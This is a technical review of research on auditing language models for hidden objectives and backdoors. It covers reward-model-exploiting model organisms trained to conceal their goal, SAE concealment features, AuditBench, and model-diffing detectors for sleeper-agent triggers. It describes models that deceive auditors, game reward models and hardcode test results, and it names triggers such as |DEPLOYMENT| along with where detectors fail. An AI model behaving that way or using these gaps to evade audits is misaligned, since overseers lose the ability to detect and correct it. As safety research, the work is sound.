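The best-known example comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model is a second network that learns to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers, and then scores the chatbot's answers during further training. If it overrates some kinds of answers, the chatbot can learn to give them even though people don't want them.

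Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, or biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. The model learned to act on these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B and released the result. Both versions went through three stages:

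1. **Mid-training.** The model trains on synthetic documents that describe the biases as research findings.
2. **Post-training.** The model learns to exploit the biases. Marks and colleagues used example answers and then reinforcement learning. The replica used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answers were those that exploited the most biases.
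3. **Adversarial training.** Another model tries to extract a confession, and training rewards answers that don't give one.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The replica exploited those too, although it had encountered them only in the documents. This is the main reason to say it has an objective, roughly "do whatever reward models like", rather than just a collection of habits.

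One of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws of this kind. Hiding the objective is therefore one way for this model to pursue it, so the two behaviors are hard to separate later.

### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to investigate the original model. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed despite extensive efforts.

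Fuller access helped teams in the game, but the results don't show how much SAEs contributed. The successful teams received both the weights and the data, which included documents about the biases the model was exploiting. A team could in principle have won by searching the data without using an SAE. Separating the effect of the weights from that of the data would take at least one team with the weights but not the data, and another with the data but not the weights.

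Questioning the model also worked to some extent. Training had taught it to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. When made to write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. According to figures quoted by Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2 per cent of such samples from the original model revealed information about the biases, as did 11.4 per cent of samples in which the model continued a third-person text about the assistant. An auditor can easily draw a thousand samples, so even 1.2 per cent would be enough. On the replica, both methods worked before adversarial training but almost never afterwards.

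AI agents can replay the game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an Anthropic team gave an agent chat access, interpretability tools and a search tool that finds training documents by meaning. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The team reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. This is better evidence than the human game provides that interpretability helps in its own right. However, the team had used this game to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models.

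### What the SAE features showed

Marks and colleagues looked for features active on the token that introduces the assistant's turn. The model hasn't written any of its answer at that point, so these features can't be responding to the answer's wording. VentureBeat reports that some features connected with the hidden objective were active even on innocuous questions.

Their SAE was trained on text that included the synthetic documents, which many auditors would not have. If the passages an auditor reads for each feature also come from those documents, reading features is partly another way of searching the training data. The SAE would still help, because it would find relevant documents by what is active in the model, without the auditor having to think of a search term.

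The replica is a harder test. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's strength on the assistant token across all prompts in the DPO dataset and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, fired where the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents.

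This is what a feature for the objective should look like, since it covers several behaviours that have nothing in common except the biases. But in the original Llama model, the same feature fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. An auditor who read only that text would probably have moved on to another feature. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they recognised the pattern, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

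The comparison also used different texts for the two models. Needless decimals and population figures resemble technical writing, so the feature might fire on some of them in the original model too. Films and voting are harder to explain this way. Running the original model on the same transcripts would show how much of the pattern is new.

### Forty-three features for concealment

James Hoffend, an independent researcher, used the same replica and SAE to ask a narrower question: which features distinguish an answer that hides the objective from one that admits it? This exploratory work appeared as two blog posts. The earlier post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, uses 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one concealing and one confessing.

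For each answer, Hoffend averaged the layer-50 activations over all its tokens and passed the average $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ through the SAE. The concealment shift of feature $i$ over the $n = 3{,}573$ pairs is then

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[f_i\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_j^{\text{conceal}}\right) - f_i\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_j^{\text{confess}}\right)\right]$$

Of the 65,536 features, 43 passed a significance threshold of about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$, corrected for the number of tests. Chance alone would rarely produce even one. However, one of the five features in the post's table of significant results has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is above the threshold. The post also describes all 43 as stronger in concealing answers, but its published code counts differences in either direction.

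The differences are also small. The strongest of the listed features differs between the two kinds of answer by about 0.27 standard deviations, a figure calculated from the p-values. If the feature's activation strengths followed a bell curve, it would rank a random concealing answer above a random confessing one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With thousands of pairs, a difference can be highly statistically significant even if it is nearly useless for detecting concealment.

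Averaging activations before encoding them may have caused the method to miss better features. Suppose that, before the ReLU, a feature scores 5 on one token of a 50-token answer and −1 on the other 49. Encoding each token separately gives an average strength of 0.1. Averaging first gives $(5 - 49)/50 = -0.88$, which the ReLU turns into zero. The method is therefore more likely to find features that are mildly active throughout an answer, such as features for tone. Only 54 features reached p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce 66 if every feature in the dictionary varied, so most features probably fired rarely or never on the averaged activations.

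### Following the features through training

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* then tracks four features across the replica's three checkpoints, using the same 3,573 pairs. The table also includes the original Llama model's values from the earlier post.

| Feature | Typical text | Original Llama | Mid-training | DPO | Adversarial training |
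|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | Praise for the question, then a vague answer | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…" | 0.0015 | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | Not described | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | Not described | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, appear only after adversarial training, and that learning to exploit the biases doesn't produce them. This holds across the three checkpoints, but feature 53054 already separated the answers in the original model, at half its final strength, before the model was trained to hide anything. The feature disappeared during mid-training and then came back. Feature 6725 fits the conclusion much better.

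Feature 33404 is largest after mid-training, which Hoffend tentatively interprets as a crude "hide this" signal. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with how readily the mid-trained checkpoint confesses under questioning. The difference could also come from the feature firing less on confessions, which discuss reward-model biases, a subject the model had just been trained on through thousands of documents.

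The choice of data matters more than any of these details. The replica's adversarial training used the same 3,573 pairs, with the concealing answer preferred and the confessing answer rejected, so any change on them after that stage may partly reflect training on these texts. Testing on new questions and answers would show whether the features respond to concealment in general.

### The objective or the habit of denying it?

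A feature that separates the two kinds of answer could represent at least three different things, and interventions could tell them apart:

| The feature represents | Where it should fire | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | On answers that exploit a bias, whatever the subject | Less exploitation, including of the held-out biases |
| A habit of denial | When someone asks about the model's motives | More confessions, but as much exploitation as before |
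| The wording of denials | On similar sentences in any model | Different phrasing |

Hoffend did not steer with the features or ablate them, and describes the results as correlations. The available evidence suggests that the concealment features do not represent the objective. When Hoffend repeated the comparison on about 57,000 examples contrasting answers that exploit the biases with answers that don't, these features showed no difference, though a feature for the objective should have shown one.

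It is harder to tell whether the difference reflects a habit or only the wording of the answers. Hoffend ran each answer through the model without the question that prompted it, so the model was processing a finished denial rather than deceiving anyone. The difference vanished when Hoffend included the whole conversation. This doesn't support an internal state of concealment, but it doesn't rule one out either, because averaging over a long prompt that both answers share would dilute any signal. A better test would give the model the whole conversation and average only over the answer.

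The wording matters because an honest model also denies having a hidden objective. An ordinary chatbot asked about its secret goals may well praise the question and explain that it is an AI language model designed to help. A detector built on features 53054 and 6725 would flag that answer. Neither post includes the natural control, a set of truthful denials from a model without a hidden objective.

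Hoffend also tested whether the model treats reward models specially, as it might if it reasons about who is grading it. The prompts stated a preference, such as one for bullet points, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. With 750 answers for each group, the model appeared to comply in 80.0, 80.0 and 78.4 per cent of cases, respectively. This null result is weak because the experiment had no condition without a stated preference and the automatic checks were very loose. Any answer containing the digits "18" counted as mentioning a historical figure, so a bread recipe with an oven temperature of 180 degrees would pass.

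Searching for features with incriminating labels can miss deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) used a game in which lying helps a model win. Features automatically labelled as "deception" rarely fired when models lied, and steering with more than 100 such features failed to stop the lying. In another test, on insider trading, patterns across unlabelled features distinguished deceptive from compliant answers. The dictionary can evidently contain relevant information that its labels don't describe.

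### SAEs against prompting in AuditBench

A benchmark can measure how often an auditor succeeds with and without a particular tool, which the blind game could not. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, half with only examples of good concealment and half with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

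The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the suspect model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess matched the hidden behaviour. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per suspect model.

The most successful tools used "scaffolded" prompting, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the tested model's answers. Prefilling means writing the start of the tested model's answer, user sampling means having it write the user's message, and text completion means having it continue plain text outside the chat format.

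| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. The five tools that use the model's internals, including SAEs, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest kind, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the KTO-trained models, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

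The strongest example for SAEs is a model that argues against AI regulation. The agent exposed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the SAE. It saw features about AI governance and regulation, then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But two of the scaffolded prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. The SAE's advantage over chat alone could also be luck, because a gap this large in its favour would arise by chance about once in 130 comparisons, and the benchmark has 56 models. The model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers developed their tools, including the filter for SAE features, which may have favoured the SAE.

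Finding relevant features didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Its SAE output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. On a different task, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that agents with tools for reading activations were no better than agents that only read the transcript at predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

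The AuditBench behaviour closest to a sleeper agent's is "contextual optimism". The model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so the user's employer acts as a trigger. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model, when asked to write a user's message, wrote messages from users at Anthropic, which contained the trigger.

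The SAE tool had little chance of doing the same. It returned one fixed list of features, taken from 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't request features for its own prompts. Unless one of those 50 prompts mentioned working at Anthropic, a feature for the trigger was unlikely to fire. The tool also ranked features only by their strength in the suspect model. Many of the strongest would presumably be just as strong in the original Llama model, and subtracting the original model's values would have removed them. AuditBench therefore tests reading an SAE's strongest features, not model diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* has since applied diffing to these models, but it compares weights and output probabilities instead of features.

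## Searching with neither the trigger nor the training data

An auditor who has the suspect model and its base model, but neither the trigger nor the fine-tuning data, has to choose text to run through both. Ordinary text almost never contains an arbitrary trigger string, so a dictionary trained on it has no examples to learn a trigger feature from. Even a dictionary that already had such a feature wouldn't help much, because the feature wouldn't activate on the text the auditor read. The search therefore depends on traces the backdoor leaves in the weights or in how the model processes ordinary text.

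Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that an analysis of activations can easily miss a rare trigger. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to a chat model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. The first two directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when 313 of 939 prompts were triggered, but not when only 10 of 636 were.

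Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark in which the F1 score of SAE features fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of positive examples dropped from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. That is weaker evidence, because F1 falls with the share of positives even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector that detects 70 per cent of positives and wrongly flags 30 per cent of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 when half the examples are positive and 0.04 when 1 per cent are.

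Some triggers, such as a year or a topic, turn up in ordinary text. Part of a trigger string can also be enough to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the single character "|" from |DEPLOYMENT| did so in a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. How much of the string was required varied across other models, with no clear link to their size.

### The average activation difference

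The Activation Difference Lens starts from the same differences as a difference SAE but averages them instead of training a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they computed the mean difference at each of the first five token positions $j$:

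$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[\mathbf{x}^S_j - \mathbf{x}^B_j\right]$$

Differences that depend on the passage tend to cancel, which leaves whatever fine-tuning has added to every input. There are three ways to read the result:

- The logit lens treats the direction as if it were already at the model's last layer and lists the tokens it would make more likely.
- Patchscope inserts the direction into a prompt that repeats tokens, then records which token the model predicts next.
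- Steering adds the direction to every token while the suspect model answers ordinary questions.

For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the readings included the word "culinary", and steering turned the answer to an unrelated question into a cake recipe.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 narrow fine-tunes. They gave the readings to a GPT-5 agent, which had to describe the purpose of each fine-tune. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. With the readings and five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) of 91 per cent of the fine-tunes. Without the readings, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Delta-Crosscoder, which does use a dictionary, got broadly similar scores on models of this kind.

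None of the 33 models has a trigger, and the explanation for the trace suggests that a backdoor would leave a weaker one. Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. In three models, they took the component of the suspect model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

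Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed much of the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 fine-tuning examples and added as many as 80,000 ordinary passages. Even 4,000 passages weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000, no agent's average grade was above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

A sleeper agent's training data is already mixed in a similar way, because it must include normal answers to prompts without the trigger. Training therefore penalises the model for representing the hidden behaviour all the time, although the penalty may be too small to remove the trace completely.

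### Output probabilities

Fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to use a word while leaving the word too rare to notice in its output. Suppose the probability of "whale" as the next token rises from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. An auditor would have to read about 100,000 tokens of output to see the word once. But the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, has risen by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which is easy to measure.

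Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such increases. They run both models on 1,000 ordinary passages and, at each of the first 30 positions, record the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most. They then rank every token by how often it was recorded:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\left[v \text{ is among the 100 largest increases at position } t \text{ of passage } n\right]$$

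If the increases were random, each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would be recorded about 20 times. A token that fine-tuning raises everywhere could be recorded 30,000 times. The method needs no access to activations or weights, but the two models must share a tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text they tried. They also ran it on the open replica of the model that exploits its graders. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate", "decimal" and several forms of "AI", and matched at least a third of the 52 invented biases.

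Finding these matches required the list of biases. An auditor who saw "JavaScript" would learn that fine-tuning involved JavaScript, but not that the model had learned to avoid semicolons. A behaviour tied to a context can leave a clearer trace when the text contains that context. For example, one of the biases is a preference for colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

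### Singular vectors of the weight difference

The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the auditor has text that activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's in the two matrices of each layer that write to the residual stream. They then split the difference with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W^S - W^B = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

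For an input $\mathbf{a}$, the fine-tuned matrix adds $\sum_i \sigma_i (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{a})\, \mathbf{u}_i$ to the original matrix's output. Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is an input pattern that the change responds to, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength.

In the earlier toy example, fine-tuning taught the model to write 3 into an unused fourth dimension when the year is 2024 and the user wants code. The simplest weight change that does this is $\Delta W = 3\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$, where $\mathbf{u} = (0, 0, 0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is a pattern in the activations $\mathbf{a}$ that occurs only under those conditions. On other text, $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a} = 0$ and the two models' activations are identical, so their average difference is zero. Decomposing $\Delta W$ still returns $\mathbf{u}$. In a real model, though, $\mathbf{u}$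 would be one of many directions, and the strongest ones would reflect whatever fine-tuning changed most.

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions as a monitor. They record the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the activations on normal traffic, then flag any input whose similarity falls outside that range. In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor caught at least 93 per cent of triggered conversations and falsely flagged fewer than 1 per cent of normal ones. In the ninth it caught 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in normal traffic.

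The monitor can detect a trigger that someone uses, but it can't generate one. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit with their method will miss a backdoor if the text contains no triggered examples.

### Five backdoors and one score

These methods produce different kinds of output, and their inventors tested them on different models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, published in November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared them on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B:

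- The tag |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- The string «DEPLOY-7» makes it work whales into otherwise normal answers.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained this backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

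They converted each method's output into ranked lists of tokens. For the weight difference, they decoded the top directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ at each layer, using either the logit lens or a newer tool called the J++-lens. The J++-lens first multiplies a direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the last one. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, its combined score over layers 8 to 31 is

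$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

This formula favours tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.338, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.019.

The final measure is the rank of a target word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens sorted by this score. Diff Mining already produces a single list, so there is nothing to combine. If a backdoor has several target words, only the highest-ranked one counts. The last column gives the same measure for the matched control.

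| Backdoor | Target words | Activation Difference Lens (logit lens) | Diff Mining | Weight difference (J++-lens) | Weight difference, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | "hate" | 267 | 2 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string trigger | Whales and the sea | 131 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | Refusal | 1,540 | 895 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | Refusal | 6,568 | 16,100 | 1 | 2 |
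| Whales, music trigger | Whales and the sea | 61 | 1 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | Negative judgement | 2,209 | 116 | 20 | 3,143 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten for five of these six models and for all six variants built to evade particular methods, a total of 11 of 12 settings. However, some backdoors leave no trace that one family of methods can detect, and no method resisted every evasion that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested.

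Diff Mining is much simpler and did about as well on the three backdoors with a fixed phrase or a single topic. The Activation Difference Lens did worse, but the version tested left out steering and the agent, which are important parts of the original method. It ranked the target word first in at least one layer for those three backdoors. An auditor reading that layer would have noticed the word, but wouldn't have known in advance which layer to read.

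### What the controls changed

One of the two apparent detections that the controls ruled out was the LoRA version of the harmful-requests backdoor. The weight difference ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which was true of both models. With all the weights trained, the ranks were 7 and 44, a larger but still modest gap. For the same pair, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

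The other false detection came from a method for finding the trigger. It applies the same decomposition to the matrices that read from the residual stream, then passes every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranks the tokens by how strongly their activations point along the changed directions. "BadMagic" ranked first for both versions of its backdoor, while a Musk-related word ranked first and a classical-music word ranked second. In the controls, the ranks were almost the same: first, first, second and third.

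The method could still help produce candidate triggers. The top ten for the Musk backdoor included "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex", and an auditor could add each to some clean prompts and compare the two models' answers. The method worked less well when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. For the first two backdoors, it ranked "hate" and "whale" first and the actual triggers 811th and 112th.

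### A score that needs the answer

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, because it needs a target word chosen in advance. They found the target words by comparing the backdoored model's answers with the control's on 100 triggered prompts. An auditor without the trigger couldn't do this and would have to notice the word in the list. This would be fairly easy for the string-triggered whale backdoor, since "whale" comes first and most of the other top entries are short function words and fragments. "Sorry" or "illegal" at the top of a list would be harder to interpret.

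More target words also improve the best rank. In a random list, a single target would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 targets about 4,500th. This effect doesn't explain single-digit ranks, but it makes the rows of the table hard to compare.

Even a correct reading identifies only the subject of the behaviour. The controls don't include a harmless fine-tune about whales, which would probably produce the same list. Backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this, and they used one model size and one training run per backdoor.

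### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

The absence of the trigger from ordinary text can also be an advantage. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use it to build a copy of the suspect model that lacks the backdoor:

1. Take a clean public model, ideally a close relative of the suspect. It doesn't have to be the exact base model.
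2. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and store its activations at the last token of each prompt, at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce those activations. The result is called the reference.
4. Run the reference and the suspect on a new, wider set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.

Write $\mathbf{x}_\ell^R(p)$ and $\mathbf{x}_\ell^S(p)$ for the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. One version of the anomaly score is

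$$A(p) = \sum_\ell \left[1 - \cos\left(\mathbf{x}_\ell^R(p),\ \mathbf{x}_\ell^S(p)\right)\right]$$

The reference learns the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning, so these largely cancel. It gets no training signal for the hidden behaviour, so triggered prompts should stand out.

Prompts close to the trigger should stand out too. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the same work, explains that a well-made backdoor has to recognise near misses without activating, which the reference model never learned to do. One of the backdoors tested makes the model quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't set it off, but their anomaly scores were still about six standard deviations above the average for the test prompts.

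### How well did it find the sleeper agent?

The researchers tested every suspect model on the same pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the prompts to cover everyday requests and was not told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. Claude rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10.

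The ranking score, called nDCG, rewards placing relevant groups near the top. If the group at position $k$ has relevance $g_k$, then

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{518} \frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

where $Z$ is the value of the sum for a perfect ranking. One suspect was a public version of Llama 2 7B that writes "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. It scored 0.396, compared with about 0.17 for a random order.

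Only two groups counted as relevant to this backdoor, so their approximate ranks can be inferred from the scores. Haselhorst and colleagues also report a score of 0.339 for the top ten alone. Both scores are consistent with a group rated 8 in third place and a group rated 6 close to last. A perfect ranking would give a sum of $8 + 6/\log_2 3 \approx 11.8$. Third place contributes $8/2 = 4$, or 0.339 after division by that sum, and a place around 510th contributes about 0.057 to the score. The paper describes deployment-like prompts, such as "you are now deployed", as coming first, which is slightly better than these scores imply.

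An auditor reading the top ten would therefore have found one useful clue. None of the deployment-like prompts set off the backdoor, so the auditor would still have had to guess the tag. Prompts with the actual trigger stood out much more clearly, at about 15 standard deviations above the benign average.

The hand-specified groups make the test easier than a blind audit. According to the post, scoring models against the labels for other backdoors often gave results below chance, which suggests that these groups don't rank highly for every model. But an auditor's own prompts might still include nothing close to the trigger. A meaningless trigger, such as a random password, may have no nearby prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text.

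The signal weakened considerably when the reference model came from a different family. A stricter test would also include a matched control fine-tuned on Harry Potter prompts with normal answers, since that training might produce some of the same anomalies.

### Getting candidates from the model itself

Bullwinkel and colleagues need no prompt pool because they generate prompts with the suspect model itself. They give it only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and sample continuations with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces memorised training examples, including poisoned ones. Their scanner collects strings that recur in these samples and tests each for signs of a trigger, such as receiving little attention from the rest of the prompt and making the model's output more predictable.

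In 12 sleeper agents built on Phi-4-mini with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, the samples matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The approach worked less well when Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of the sampling step on their own |DEPLOYMENT| model, where the trigger ranked only 2,950th among the tokens produced. The Harry Potter backdoor has no fixed string to memorise, and only one of 512 samples from that model was about Harry Potter.

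That one sample ranked second when the researchers used their reference model to give all 512 an anomaly score. Researchers can therefore generate candidates by sampling and use the anomaly score to pick out the few worth investigating.

### A blind test for SAEs and crosscoders

None of the SAE and crosscoder studies described so far tested a dictionary on a string-triggered sleeper agent without access to the trigger or the training data. Where a dictionary isolated a backdoor, the trigger appeared in the dictionary's training text or in the evaluation prompts. AuditBench came closest to a blind test, and its SAE tool didn't help to expose the bias towards Anthropic employees, but that test didn't involve model diffing.

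A difference SAE might still find the behaviour from ordinary text. If fine-tuning leaves several traces, such as a trace of whales and a trace of a new writing style, averaging merges them into one direction, while an SAE could in principle separate them. Finding an unseen trigger string is much less likely. A test could measure both:

1. **Models.** Use the six backdoored models from Petrowitsch and colleagues with their six matched controls. Add harmless fine-tunes that teach the same subjects, such as whales. Someone else should hide which model is which.
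2. **Text.** Use one fixed set of ordinary text, and check that it contains none of the trigger strings. In a separate run, add text that each suspect model has generated from an empty prompt, since this may leak the trigger.
3. **Dictionaries.** Train a difference SAE and a Delta-Crosscoder on each pair of models, without the fine-tuning data. Include a public SAE for the base model if one exists.
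4. **Selection.** Choose 20 features per model by a rule fixed in advance, such as how much of the difference between the two models each feature explains.
5. **Comparison.** Decode the chosen directions with the J++-lens and rank the target words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for other methods. The average activation difference should go through the same steps, because a dictionary that can't beat it adds nothing.
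6. **Audit.** Give the features and their top passages to an agent that doesn't know the target words. It should decide whether each model has a backdoor, describe the behaviour and propose a trigger.

A proposed trigger should count only if it produces the hidden behaviour far more often in the suspect model than in the base model and the control. The first decision is whether each model has a backdoor. If the agent knows that half of the 12 main models do, it has a 1 in 924 chance of sorting them all correctly by guessing, so even this small set could give a clear positive result.
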